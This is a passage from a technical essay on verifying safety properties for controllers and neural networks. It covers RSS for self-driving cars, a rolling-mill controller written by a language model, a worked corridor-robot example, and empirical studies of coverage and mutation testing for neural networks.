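or zero if this is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a until then. After that it brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at B at most. If the gap ever becomes too small, the rear car must respond in this way until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous moments that such a car never hits the one in front, as long as the front car keeps to the limit B and does not reverse.

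For example, suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and the rear car may accelerate at 0.3g during it (g is the acceleration due to gravity). If b is 0.6g and B is 1g, the safe gap is 40.5 metres. But if the front car brakes at 1.3g, the rear car needs about 48 metres, so at 40.5 metres it can crash while obeying the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case, and they want regulators to choose the values. Raising B makes the assumption safer but lengthens every gap, and an unlimited B would make the car treat all moving traffic ahead as if it stood still. The proof therefore depends on a number that people must choose by deciding how much risk and delay to accept.

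Koopman and colleagues reviewed the rule with funding from Intel, which owned Mobileye and employed one of the reviewers. They found an error unrelated to unwritten intent. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but a rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car while both are still slowing down. If the front car can brake at only 0.3g and the rear car at 1g, the original formula requires no gap in the example above, whereas the corrected one requires 1.4 metres. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but the stated result omits this condition. The reviewers used physics and simulation to find the error, the kind of checking that sceptics say has limits.

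Koopman and colleagues' other findings support the sceptics more. The proof does not cover a front car that hits a fallen boulder and stops abruptly, a front car that swerves to reveal a slower one just ahead, brakes that fade, or a road that suddenly turns slippery. On ice, where the rear car may brake at only 0.05g, the required gap in the example grows from 40.5 to 695 metres, which nobody would accept on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own proof and its own gap. The car then has to identify which set of conditions it is in, and the evidence that it does so correctly is only statistical.

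Critics also object to which outcomes the properties are meant to prevent. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman argues that vehicles can behave unsafely without being blamed, for instance by braking for no reason. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) adds that RSS can blame a car for breaking its rules even when breaking them helped other road users. A property set could be adequate for avoiding blame and still allow many crashes that passengers would want the car to avoid.

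Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replies that critics misread RSS as a way to escape liability. Under RSS, a green light does not entitle the car to hit a vehicle that is blocking the junction, and the car may cross a solid line to avoid a collision. Shashua also reports that Mobileye compared RSS with 37 crash types, covering 99.4% of some six million crashes in a study by the US road safety agency, and found none where blame under RSS contradicted common sense. He says the company can update the model if such a case turns up. He adds that the industry has no clear alternative, and that without one, companies will compete over who has more sensors or test miles.

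This is a good defence of having explicit rules, since outsiders could find the faulty formula only because Mobileye had published it. The 37 crash types are weaker evidence, because they come from human drivers, while automated cars may crash in new ways, and because agreement about blame after a crash does not show that the rules would have prevented it.

RSS also does not establish whether traffic keeps moving. Its developers wanted the rules to be useful as well as safe, but their proof concerns collisions. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to air taxis, notes that the effect of RSS on traffic flow is not guaranteed.

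### A rolling mill that stalled

A hot rolling mill squeezes a heated steel slab between rollers in repeated passes until the slab reaches a target thickness. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for a simulated mill. The controllers are short Python programs rather than neural networks, so a solver could reason about much of their code directly. The solver proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers: the controller never rolls the slab thinner than the target, never exceeds the mill's limit for one pass, and never outputs a negative reduction.

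The controller that scored highest in development failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs under conditions not used to develop it. A simple controller that the researchers wrote by hand failed on only two.

In one of the five, the slab had to go from 100 mm to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, the controller had 3.400015 mm left to remove, but the largest reduction allowed in one pass was 3.4 mm. Because of the extra 0.000015 mm, the controller skipped its finishing step, which applies when a single pass can remove the rest. Its ordinary rule then requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores requests below 1 mm, so the slab stayed at 5.400015 mm and the controller repeated the request until the run ended.

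Each of these requests satisfied all three safety properties. Siboni and colleagues give a property that would have caught the fault:

at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is allowed ⟹ the requested reduction is at least 1 mm

This is an open-loop property, like the other three. It rules out the stall but not slow progress. A controller that removed 1 mm per pass would satisfy it but would need 98 passes for this slab, and the simulator stops after 25.

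Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which forbid something bad, from liveness or progress properties, which require something good to happen eventually. A list of prohibitions alone permits a policy that stands still, unless one of them forbids it. The mill's three properties may still be adequate in the sense defined earlier, because nobody counted a stalled slab as unsafe. In other systems stalling is dangerous, as when a self-driving car stops on a railway crossing. Engineers should therefore decide explicitly, for each system, whether failing to act counts as unsafe.

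Sceptics can point out that neither the score used in development nor the audit's full list of 11 properties revealed the stall. The researchers found it by running the controllers in new conditions. But one of the 11 properties, that a thicker slab should get a larger reduction, could have exposed the underlying fault. With a target of 5 mm, the controller requests a 2 mm reduction at a thickness of 7 mm, but at 7.05 mm it requests only 0.7 mm, a reduction the simulator would ignore. Because of a bug, an early version of the audit tool wrongly reported this property as proved for 63 controllers, including this one. The corrected version could neither prove nor disprove the property, so it tested 207 inputs, none of which revealed the violation.

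A mutation check would also have taken little work here. If an engineer replaces every requested reduction with zero, the three safety properties still hold. This shows that none of them requires the slab to get thinner, but a person still has to decide that it should.

### What the sceptics' alternative lacks

Defenders of internal checks can accept that no proof can show that a set of properties matches what its designers intended. They can still run the checks, because many real gaps are as easy to find as the ones IronSpec's sanity checker flagged. An engineer who skips a check because it cannot find everything will miss errors it would have caught with little effort.

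The sceptics' argument can also apply to hazard analysis, which produces another written list. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues for using STPA on advanced AI and acknowledges that critics may find the method subjective. The paper replies that expert judgement may be the best option where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. It also says that the completeness of a hazard analysis is hard to verify unless the method is systematic.

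A systematic method helps only with the items already on the list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which language models carry out STPA. For each command of each controller, the tool creates a slot for each of the four ways the command could be unsafe, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. The result is complete for the commands on the list, but the model writes the losses, the hazards and the diagram of controllers freely, and a command missing from the diagram gets no slots. The thoroughness of the analysis also depends heavily on who or what carries it out. Models from five companies produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. When the researchers applied the tool to its own design, a strong pair of models recovered all eight of the rules they had set for governing such tools, and a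 weaker pair recovered three.

Engineers can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and software inspectors have used the same method to estimate the number of undiscovered defects. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and another lists 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 15 may be about half of the total. That would make the total 30, and since the teams have found 25 between them, about five would remain. But this calculation assumes that the teams overlook different things. If both work from the same drawings of the corridor and the drawings leave out the door, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. The estimate is more reliable if the second team includes people who use the corridor every day.

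## Whether a score can separate an adequate property set from an inadequate one

Even when everyone agrees which states are unsafe, an engineer still has to find out whether the properties keep every policy away from them. A single score would make this much easier, and input coverage, completeness checks and mutation analysis can each supply one. For the corridor robot, which must stop before it reaches p = 9, we can calculate all three by hand and compare them with the right answer.

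### Two property sets with the same scores

Property set A forbids accelerating at p = 7 and requires braking at p = 8. Property set B is as follows:

- brake at (6,2), (7,2) and (8,1);
- do not accelerate at (6,1), (7,1) or (8,0).

The robot may start in any state except (8,2), from which it would collide even if it braked. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) calls such a state an "inevitable collision state".

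In the other 26 states, nine combinations of state and action make the robot collide or enter (8,2). B forbids exactly those nine, so every policy that satisfies B is safe. B is the rule derived from the safety of the whole system, written out state by state. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) describes a controller that forbids only what safety requires as minimally restrictive, because no other safe controller allows more.

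A is inadequate, because it lets the robot hold its speed at (7,2) and crash. Yet the usual scores are identical:

- **Input coverage.** A applies in the six states at p = 7 and p = 8, and B applies in the six states it names. Both cover 6 of 27 states, or 22%.
- **Completeness.** A fixes the action in the three states at p = 8, and B fixes it in the three where it requires braking. Both score 3 of 27.
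- **Mutation score.** The trained policy accelerates up to p = 5 and brakes from p = 6. Changing its action in one state gives 54 mutants, two per state. A rejects one mutant in each state at p = 7 and two in each state at p = 8. B rejects two wherever it requires braking and one in each of its other three states. Both reject 9 of 54.

These scores measure how much the properties constrain the policy, but adequacy depends on where they constrain it. Tests of working software can also leave an important requirement unchecked. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes an air traffic control simulator in which an aircraft was supposed to circle over a fixed point but flew a correctly shaped loop 8.5 nautical miles away. Property tests written specifically for this manoeuvre passed throughout because they checked only the order of the loop's legs, not the aircraft's position.

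### Mutants that behave alike

The tie depends partly on whether equivalent mutants are counted. Holding and accelerating move the robot identically at speed 2, as do braking and holding at speed 0. Nine of the 54 mutants therefore behave exactly like the trained policy: six that hold at speed 2 up to p = 5, and three that hold at speed 0 from p = 6. Equivalent mutants usually lower a score, but one of these adds to A's count, because A rejects holding at (8,0) even though the robot stands still there whether it brakes or holds. Without the nine equivalent mutants, A rejects 8 of 45 and B rejects 9.

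Another nine pairs of mutants behave differently from the trained policy, but the two mutants in each pair behave identically. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) warns that any number of duplicates are worth only one mutant, yet the score counts them all. Counting each pair once leaves 36 distinct changes in behaviour, of which A excludes six and B seven. These counts treat a behaviour as excluded only if the set rejects both copies. At (7,2), A forbids accelerating but allows holding, which has the same effect. If a tool happened to keep only the accelerating copy, A would also have seven rejections and the two sets would tie again.

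These corrections favour B slightly, but only by luck. The repaired version of A, which requires braking at both p = 7 and p = 8, scores at least as well as B on every measure of amount but is still inadequate.

| Measure | A | Repaired A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States constrained, of 27 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| States with the action fixed, of 27 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Mutants rejected, of 54 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Without equivalent mutants, of 45 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
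| Duplicates counted once, of 36 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Dangerous mutants rejected, of 9 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Dangerous, duplicates counted once, of 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Adequate | no | no | yes |

A useless property can score even higher. Suppose the only property is "always accelerate at p = 5 or below", which the trained policy satisfies. It fixes the action in 18 of the 27 states and rejects 36 of the 54 mutants, but it allows any action near the wall.

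### Keeping only the dangerous mutants

The last rows of the table count only the nine mutants that can collide from some start other than (8,2). The other 45 all satisfy B, so none of them can collide.

| State | Changed action | What happens | A rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6,1) | accelerate | enters (8,2), then collides | no |
| (6,2) | hold | enters (8,2), then collides | no |
| (6,2) | accelerate | enters (8,2), then collides | no |
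| (7,1) | accelerate | collides | yes |
| (7,2) | hold | collides | no |
| (7,2) | accelerate | collides | yes |
| (8,0) | accelerate | collides | yes |
| (8,1) | hold | collides | yes |
| (8,1) | accelerate | collides | yes |

B rejects all nine mutants and A rejects five. A's other four rejections do not improve safety. It rejects accelerating at (7,0), but that takes the robot to (8,1), where it brakes and stops. It rejects holding at (8,0), but holding there changes nothing. It also rejects the two mutants at (8,2), but the robot is already certain to crash there, and neither mutant can reach that state from another start.

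*Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar filter to tests. Normally a test detects a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. The paper also requires the test to make the mutant violate a safety property, such as a limit on engine speed. For a car's transmission controller, randomly generated tests detected all 47 non-equivalent mutants by the usual standard but only 25 by the stricter one. Across four test suites and two systems, scores of 84% to 100% fell to between 42% and 57%. The experiment evaluates tests against a fixed property, whereas the corridor example evaluates the properties, but in both cases the unfiltered score counts differences that don't matter.

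The filter has also been useful for systems built from language models. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, studied systems in which several agents share a job, such as one where one agent answers customers' questions and another changes seat bookings. They created mutants by changing, among other things, which tools each agent could use and which agents it could hand work to. Of 1,084 mutants, only 177 could lead an agent to make a tool call that the original system forbids. The best of three ordinary test suites detected 72% of the mutants that changed how the agents worked together, but only 56% of the dangerous ones.

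*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) ranks each state by how much the choice of action there can change the best achievable chance of staying safe. In the corridor, that change is 1 in exactly the six states that B constrains and 0 in the other 21. A constrains only four of those six, and in one of them, (7,2), it still allows a dangerous action.

Pranger and colleagues use the ranking to decide where to test a trained policy. In a grid world with 196 states, where the agent had to avoid lava surrounded by slippery tiles, they classified every state as safe or unsafe after checking the policy's choice only 33 times. When they chose states at random, they had to check almost all of them.

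### A survivor is evidence, a score is not

A surviving mutant that reaches an unsafe state proves that a property set is inadequate, but a high score proves nothing.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examines the specifications of 3,910 verified Dafny methods. It defines a specification as strong if it allows exactly one output for each input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. This is completeness, which is a different standard from adequacy. To prove a specification weak, the tool looks for a surviving mutant and an input for which the mutant's output differs from the original method's. It found such a pair for 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications.

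For 324 methods, the tool could not prove the specification either weak or strong, so the mutation score was the only evidence. Of the 72 strong specifications in this group, 61 scored below 100% because equivalent mutants survived. Of the 252 weak ones, 21 scored 100% because the tool had not generated any mutant that survived. A cut-off at 83% would have separated the two groups much better than one at 100%, but Silva and colleagues could find that figure only because they already knew which specifications were strong. These were the hardest cases, so scores may be more accurate on ordinary ones, but the hardest cases are also where an engineer would most want to rely on a score.

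### Changes that are dangerous only together

A property set can score 100% on dangerous mutants and still be inadequate. Only five of the 54 mutants collide from the robot's real start, at rest at p = 0. The repaired version of A rejects all five, so it scores 100%, but it still permits the policy that crashes by holding at both (1,1) and (6,2).

An engineer who tried pairs of changes could easily miss this gap. Only seven of the 840 two-change mutants that satisfy the repaired set collide from the real start. A tool that tried 50 of the 840 at random would miss all seven about two times in three. This result is compatible with older evidence for the coupling effect. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (2016) cites experiments by Offutt in which the vast majority of combined faults were coupled to single ones. But adequacy requires that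 no permitted policy collides, so a rule that holds for most combined faults isn't enough.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives an example from circuit verification. A system receives one request and grants it three times, and the specification requires that every request is eventually granted. Removing any one grant leaves the specification true, but removing all three makes it false. None of the grants therefore appears to matter when they are tested one at a time.

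In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman replace this yes-or-no test with a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes after which changing the part in question would violate the specification. In the corridor, starting from rest, the trained policy's choice to brake at (7,2) has degree 1. Its choice to brake at (6,2) has degree 1/2, because the robot gets there only if some earlier choice changes too. The degree shows that the choice at (6,2) matters, which changing one choice at a time from the real start does not show. Chockler reports that computing exact degrees is infeasible for all but very small systems, although looking only for the most influential parts is manageable.

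Another option is to use larger mutations, such as one in DafnyCert that replaces a method's whole body with a default output. On a sample of 404 weak specifications that the full search had exposed, this mutation alone exposed 73% while accounting for only 0.6% of the mutants. The corridor's equivalent might be a policy that always takes the fastest action the properties allow. Under A, this policy crashes at (7,2). Under the repaired version, it moves from p = 5 to p = 7, then brakes and stops safely at p = 8. The most aggressive policy can therefore miss the gap, as it does here because it never visits p = 6.

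A better remedy in the corridor is to start the mutants from every state where a collision is still avoidable, even states where the robot would not normally begin. Three of the nine dangerous mutants then satisfy the repaired set, all at p = 6, which reveals a gap that did not show from the real start. A set of rules that each restrict the action in one state is adequate if it rejects all nine mutants, because any collision must include one of the nine dangerous actions, and rejecting a mutant means forbidding its dangerous action in that state.

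This argument fails for properties that relate one state to another. For example, a rule might require the robot to take the same action at (6,2) and (7,2). This rule rejects any single change at either state, but it accepts a policy that holds at both.

### What remains easier about testing mutants

The engineer needs a model of how the robot moves to find out which mutants can collide, and a derivation starts from the same model. With a model this small, derivation is also less work: it covers three actions in each of 27 states, or 81 cases, whereas running all 54 mutants from 26 starts takes 1,404 runs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh could filter their mutants without a model of the outside world because they defined danger as a forbidden tool call, which they could see in the record of each run.

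Mutants are more attractive when the only model is a simulator. A derivation has to account for every action in every state, but running a mutant requires only the next state at each step. A driving simulator can supply that state even if nobody can write equations for its camera images.

The engineer doesn't need to understand the policy's internals either. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) treat a trained policy as a black box, replace some of its decisions with a default action, and use the results to estimate which decisions matter. They studied performance rather than safety, but they found that ranking decisions by how often the policy visits each state worked poorly. A property set that covers the most common inputs may therefore miss the important ones.

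Anyone can also check a collision by replaying the run in the simulator, without trusting the tool that found it. The engineer can stop the search at any point and keep every gap found so far. But a mutant that doesn't collide in the runs tried may still collide from another start or after more steps, so the filter can discard a dangerous mutant as harmless, and the engineer will miss the gap it would have revealed.

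## Whether mutation and coverage scores track real faults in learned systems

The corridor is small enough that we can work out which property sets are adequate and check every score against the right answer. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so researchers have instead collected networks with known faults and measured whether test sets with higher scores find more of them. These studies score test sets rather than property sets, so an engineer who wants to use them needs to know how far their results apply to properties.

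A test for an image classifier consists of one image and its correct label. It amounts to a very narrow property that applies to only one input and allows only one output. In the corridor, a test that puts the robot at (7,2) and checks that it brakes rejects the same policies as the property "brake at (7,2)". A mutation score counts the faulty networks that a set of tests or properties rejects, so evidence about mutation scores for tests applies fairly well to properties.

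Coverage scores carry over less well from tests to safety properties, because a property covers a whole region of inputs rather than a single point. Tests also fail on harmless wrong labels, whereas a safety property should fail only when an output is dangerous, so a score that tracks ordinary mistakes may still miss the dangerous ones.

### What neuron coverage counts

A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit turns the numbers it receives into one output. In 2017, Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Engineers commonly use a similar measure for ordinary software, counting how many lines of code their tests have run. Other researchers soon proposed finer variants of neuron coverage.

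| Variant | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections reached, after dividing each unit's range of outputs on the training data into k equal parts |
| Boundary coverage | Units pushed below or above that range |
| Strong activation coverage | Units pushed above that range |
| Top-k coverage | Units that rank among the k most active in their layer for some test |
| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs of units in neighbouring layers where one alone can switch the other |

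Sign-sign coverage adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion from aviation software that requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the network version, two test inputs cover a pair of units if changing from one input to the other switches the first unit on or off, leaves the rest of its layer as it was, and also switches the second unit.

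We can write the corridor robot's trained policy as a network with two hidden units, which depend on the position p:

u₁ = max(0, p − 5) and u₂ = max(0, 6 − p)

The network brakes if u₁ is greater than u₂ and otherwise accelerates. A test at p = 0 gives u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 6, and a test at p = 8 gives u₁ = 3 and u₂ = 0. Each unit exceeds zero in one of the tests, so these two tests reach 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of zero.

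Three-section coverage is stricter. The sections for u₁ start at 0, 1 and 2, and those for u₂ start at 0, 2 and 4. The two tests reach four of the six sections, and adding tests at p = 3 and p = 6 reaches the other two. None of these four tests is at p = 7, so the rival policy, which holds its speed there and hits the wall, passes them all. The rival would fail a single test at (7,2), although that test alone scores only 50% on neuron coverage and 33% on three-section coverage.

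With much finer sections, full coverage would require a test at every position. But both units ignore speed, so every test could place the robot at rest, and a policy that holds only at (7,2) would still pass. Sign-sign coverage stays at zero whichever tests the engineer runs, because u₂ switches off whenever u₁ switches on, so no pair of tests can show the effect of either alone.

### Comparing test sets of equal size

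The first experiments on neuron coverage appeared to support it. Researchers doubled the size of an ordinary test set by adding adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a network answer wrongly. Coverage rose, and they concluded that it reflects a test set's power to find errors, but the rise could have come from the test set's larger size.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, separated the effect of adding adversarial images from the effect of adding more images of any kind. Their network's multisection coverage was 58.53% on 5,000 ordinary images. It rose to 63.83% when they added 5,000 adversarial images, and to 64.50% when they instead added 5,000 more ordinary images. The rise in the earlier experiments could therefore have come from the number of images alone.

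They then compared test sets of equal size. For nine combinations of network and data, they built 500 test sets at each size, each with a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They measured the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. This correlation is 1 if the two put the test sets in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. They used several methods of altering the inputs, which gave 29 cases. The results for two of the coverage measures, with 1,000 inputs in each test set, were as follows.

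| Correlation with the share of adversarial inputs | Multisection coverage | Strong activation coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.4 or more | 1 | 5 |
| Positive but weaker | 6 | 9 |
| Not significant | 9 | 12 |
| Negative | 13 | 3 |

Strong activation coverage did best of the five unit-based measures. Multisection coverage correlated negatively with the number of adversarial inputs more often than positively, so a team that chose the test set with the higher score would often have chosen the one with fewer adversarial inputs. Chen and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of the main comparison because it takes too long to compute on large networks.

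Two of the nine networks predict how a car should steer from camera images, so they are the closest to a controller. For one of them, the correlation for strong activation coverage changed sign depending on how the images were altered. It was 0.53 when the researchers blocked part of the image and −0.65 when they changed the lighting.

When the test sets contained only ordinary inputs, no measure's correlation reached 0.4 on any network, and for the two steering networks every correlation lay between −0.06 and 0.10. This result is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because the networks made few errors on ordinary inputs. The share of errors therefore hardly varied between test sets, and any measure would have had little to predict.

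Surprise coverage was more promising. It compares a network's internal activity on a test input with its activity on the training data, and measures how much of the range from familiar to surprising the tests cover. One version, based on how likely the activity is, had correlations of 0.4 or more for five of the nine networks. But it needs an upper limit on surprise to exclude irrelevant inputs, and nobody had a rule for choosing one. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, one correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 and another from 0.71 to −0.86.

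### A score that can fall when tests are added

Later work tried to repair neuron coverage by measuring activity more precisely. Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage in 2023, which measures how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together, without thresholds or sections. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that Neural Coverage does not qualify as a coverage measure.

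Their main objection to the score is that adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests make a unit output 10 and −10. For a single unit, the score is the variance, which here is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set finds every fault the original tests find and may find more.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and proposed counting a test only if it raises the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the engineer runs the tests with outputs 5 and −5 first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5. If those two run last, they do not count and the score stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times and found that the same images could give scores up to 10.42% apart. They also found that the last layer of each network contributed more than 89% of a total meant to describe all the layers.

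A score for property sets should meet the same standard. Input coverage and the number of mutants rejected both do, since adding a property never reduces either one and the order of the properties makes no difference. The standard is easy to meet, though, since the number of pages in the specification would also meet it.

The other half of the review concerns how researchers decide that a coverage measure works. Yuan and colleagues ranked test sets by assumed quality and checked whether each measure reproduced the ranking. For example, they ranked ordinary test images above images with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answers the same. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption on 101 mutated networks. The ordinary images detected 44 and the altered images 46, a small difference in the opposite direction from the assumed ranking.

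Kim and colleagues conclude that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. A test set of only unusual cases may find many faults while exercising little of the network, just as one failing test in ordinary software runs less code than a full suite that passes. They recommend judging coverage measures against many kinds of fault, ideally real ones made by developers, and note that the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults.

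The number of measures has kept growing. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) present a tool that runs about ten of them through one interface. These include unit-based coverage, surprise coverage, coverage of a learned summary of the inputs, coverage of the boundaries between classes, and mutation scores. The team built the tool because much of the existing software has no public code, depends on broken packages or needs elaborate preparation. It makes the scores much easier to compute, but engineers still have to find out which scores, if any, predict faults in their network.

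### Changing a network before or after training

Mutation is a more direct measure than coverage of the units a test set exercises, because it measures whether the tests detect faults. An engineer can plant a fault in the data or training program before a neural network is trained, or in the trained network itself.

| When the change happens | Examples |
|---|---|
| Before training | Mislabel some of the data, delete some of it, lower the learning rate, train for a different number of rounds, remove an activation function, use another loss function |
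| After training | Add noise to some weights, shuffle weights, silence a unit, reverse the sign of a unit's output, swap two units, remove or duplicate a layer |

DeepCrime, a tool that Humbatova and colleagues released in 2021, makes changes of the first kind. They derived its operations from studies of real faults, which drew on programmers' online questions, bug reports and interviews with experts. They defined 35 operations, and the tool implements 24 of them. Another tool, DeepMutation++, makes changes of the second kind, which resemble damage to the network more than mistakes by the people who built it.

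Changes before training take far more time, because every mutant has to be trained separately. In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) ran both tools on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. DeepMutation++ took less than 49 minutes and DeepCrime took more than 123 hours.

### When a test set counts as detecting a mutant

For ordinary code, a test detects a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Researchers have adapted this definition to networks in several ways, and the choice of definition can change the score completely.

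Take four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, all of which the original network recognises. One mutant gets the first two wrong and another gets all four wrong. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use this example to compare two definitions, and a third is easy to add:

- If one wrong answer is enough to detect a mutant, the test set detects both, and the score is 100%.
- If the test set has to detect each mutant separately for each of the ten digits, it succeeds for two digits on one mutant and three on the other. That is 5 out of 20, or 25%.
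- If the score is the average share of mutants that each image detects, the first two images detect both mutants and the last two detect one, which gives 75%.

Training adds another complication, because it involves chance. Two networks trained by the same program on the same data will usually differ on some inputs, so a wrong answer from one mutant may have nothing to do with the planted fault. DeepCrime therefore trains several copies of the original and several copies of the mutant, and counts the mutant as detected only if a statistical test finds a difference between the two groups. A related measure, the killing probability, gives each test input its own score:

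killing probability of an input = (pairs in which the original is right and the mutant is wrong) / (all pairs)

where each pair consists of one trained copy of the original and one of the mutant.

An engineer could apply the same formula to properties by replacing "right" with "satisfies the property" and "wrong" with "violates the property". A verifier gives a definite result for each trained network, but the result may differ for a network from another training run, so a single proof or counterexample is weak evidence of how a change in the training affects whether networks satisfy the property.

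### Predicting how many faults a test set will find

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues asked whether a mutation score could predict how many of a network's faults a test set would detect, before anyone labels the images. A trained network has no faulty lines of code to count, so they used a method by Aghababaeyan and colleagues that groups misclassified images with similar features and treats each group as one fault. A test set detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that group. The digit network, for example, misclassified 2,218 of its training images, which formed 307 groups.

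TEASMA then works in three steps:

1. Draw many samples of different sizes from the training images, and calculate the mutation score and the share of faults detected for each.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the share of faults from the mutation score.
3. Calculate the mutation score of a new test set and read the predicted share of faults off the curve.

The method creates mutants by making changes after training, which limits the computation it needs. On new test images, the predictions accounted for at least 94% of the variation in the actual shares for every network (R² ≥ 0.94). The typical error was about 9 percentage points, roughly half that of the best coverage measures in the same experiment.

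The curve is essential because the same raw score means different things for different networks. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to detecting about 20% of the faults in a network that reads house numbers and about 80% in one that recognises clothing. Requiring a score of 0.8 from every test set would therefore demand very different amounts of testing from one network to another.

The definition of a detected mutant mattered just as much, so a mutation score for a network means very little without it. Counting each class separately gave rank correlations of at least 0.98 between the mutation score and the share of faults detected. Accepting a single wrong answer as detection gave correlations between 0.45 and 0.92, and averaging over the images gave correlations below 0.1.

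### How much of the prediction comes from size

The TEASMA samples vary widely in size, and larger samples detect more mutants and more faults. If 0.1% of the images reveal a particular fault, a random sample of 100 images has about a 10% chance of containing one of them, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance. The same calculation applies to a mutant that few images detect. The shares of mutants and faults detected would therefore rise together as samples grew, even if the mutants had nothing in common with the faults.

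Results for the other measures in the experiment suggest that size explained much of the agreement. Surprise coverage had rank correlations of at least 0.99 with the share of faults detected. But in a study by Chen and colleagues that held size fixed, one of the two versions of surprise coverage had correlations with the share of adversarial inputs that ranged from −0.74 to 0.78. The comparison is rough because the studies used different networks and counted different things as failures.

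Property sets have the same problem. In the corridor, a rule can forbid any of the 54 actions that the trained policy does not take. If the robot may start anywhere except (8,2), a set of such rules is adequate only when it forbids all nine actions that can lead to a collision. If we build sets by forbidding actions at random, with every set size from 0 to 54 equally likely, the mutation score predicts the share of the nine dangerous actions forbidden with an R² of about 0.85. This is because larger sets forbid more actions, dangerous ones included. Sets of the same size all get the same score, however many dangerous actions they forbid. Even a random set that forbids 49 of the 54 actions, for a score of 91%, has only a 39% chance of including all nine.

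TEASMA is still useful to an engineer who draws test images at random. The engineer mainly needs to know how many to draw, and can get that number from a curve fitted to that particular network. TEASMA gives much weaker support for choosing between two test sets of equal size, or for judging properties written with a specific danger in mind.

The method also counts only faults that the available images can reveal. When Abbasishahkoo and colleagues calculated the actual share for test images, they left out every group that they had not matched to a misclassified test image. They also assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. That assumption is reasonable for estimating accuracy, but many situations are dangerous because training never included them.

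### Comparing mutants with 86 real faults

Another way to judge mutants is to compare them with mistakes people have made. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, collected 86 real faults that exist in both faulty and corrected versions. Nineteen were problems in the training data, such as missing values and duplicates. The others were mistakes in the training program, often an unsuitable activation function or learning rate. Many of these program faults combined several mistakes.

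For each fault, they mutated the corrected version with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ and trained every version five times. They then compared the mutants with the real fault, one test input at a time. If m(t) is the killing probability of input t for the mutant and f(t) is the same for the real fault, their two measures are

coupling = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t)

overlap = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ max(m(t), f(t))

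Coupling measures what share of the inputs that detect the mutant also detect the fault. Overlap is stricter because it also falls when some inputs detect the fault but not the mutant.

| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The coupling is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, and the overlap is 1.0/2.4, or 0.42. The mutant seems a fair substitute for the fault when judged by coupling, but it gives an engineer no reason to include the third input, which detects the real fault every time.

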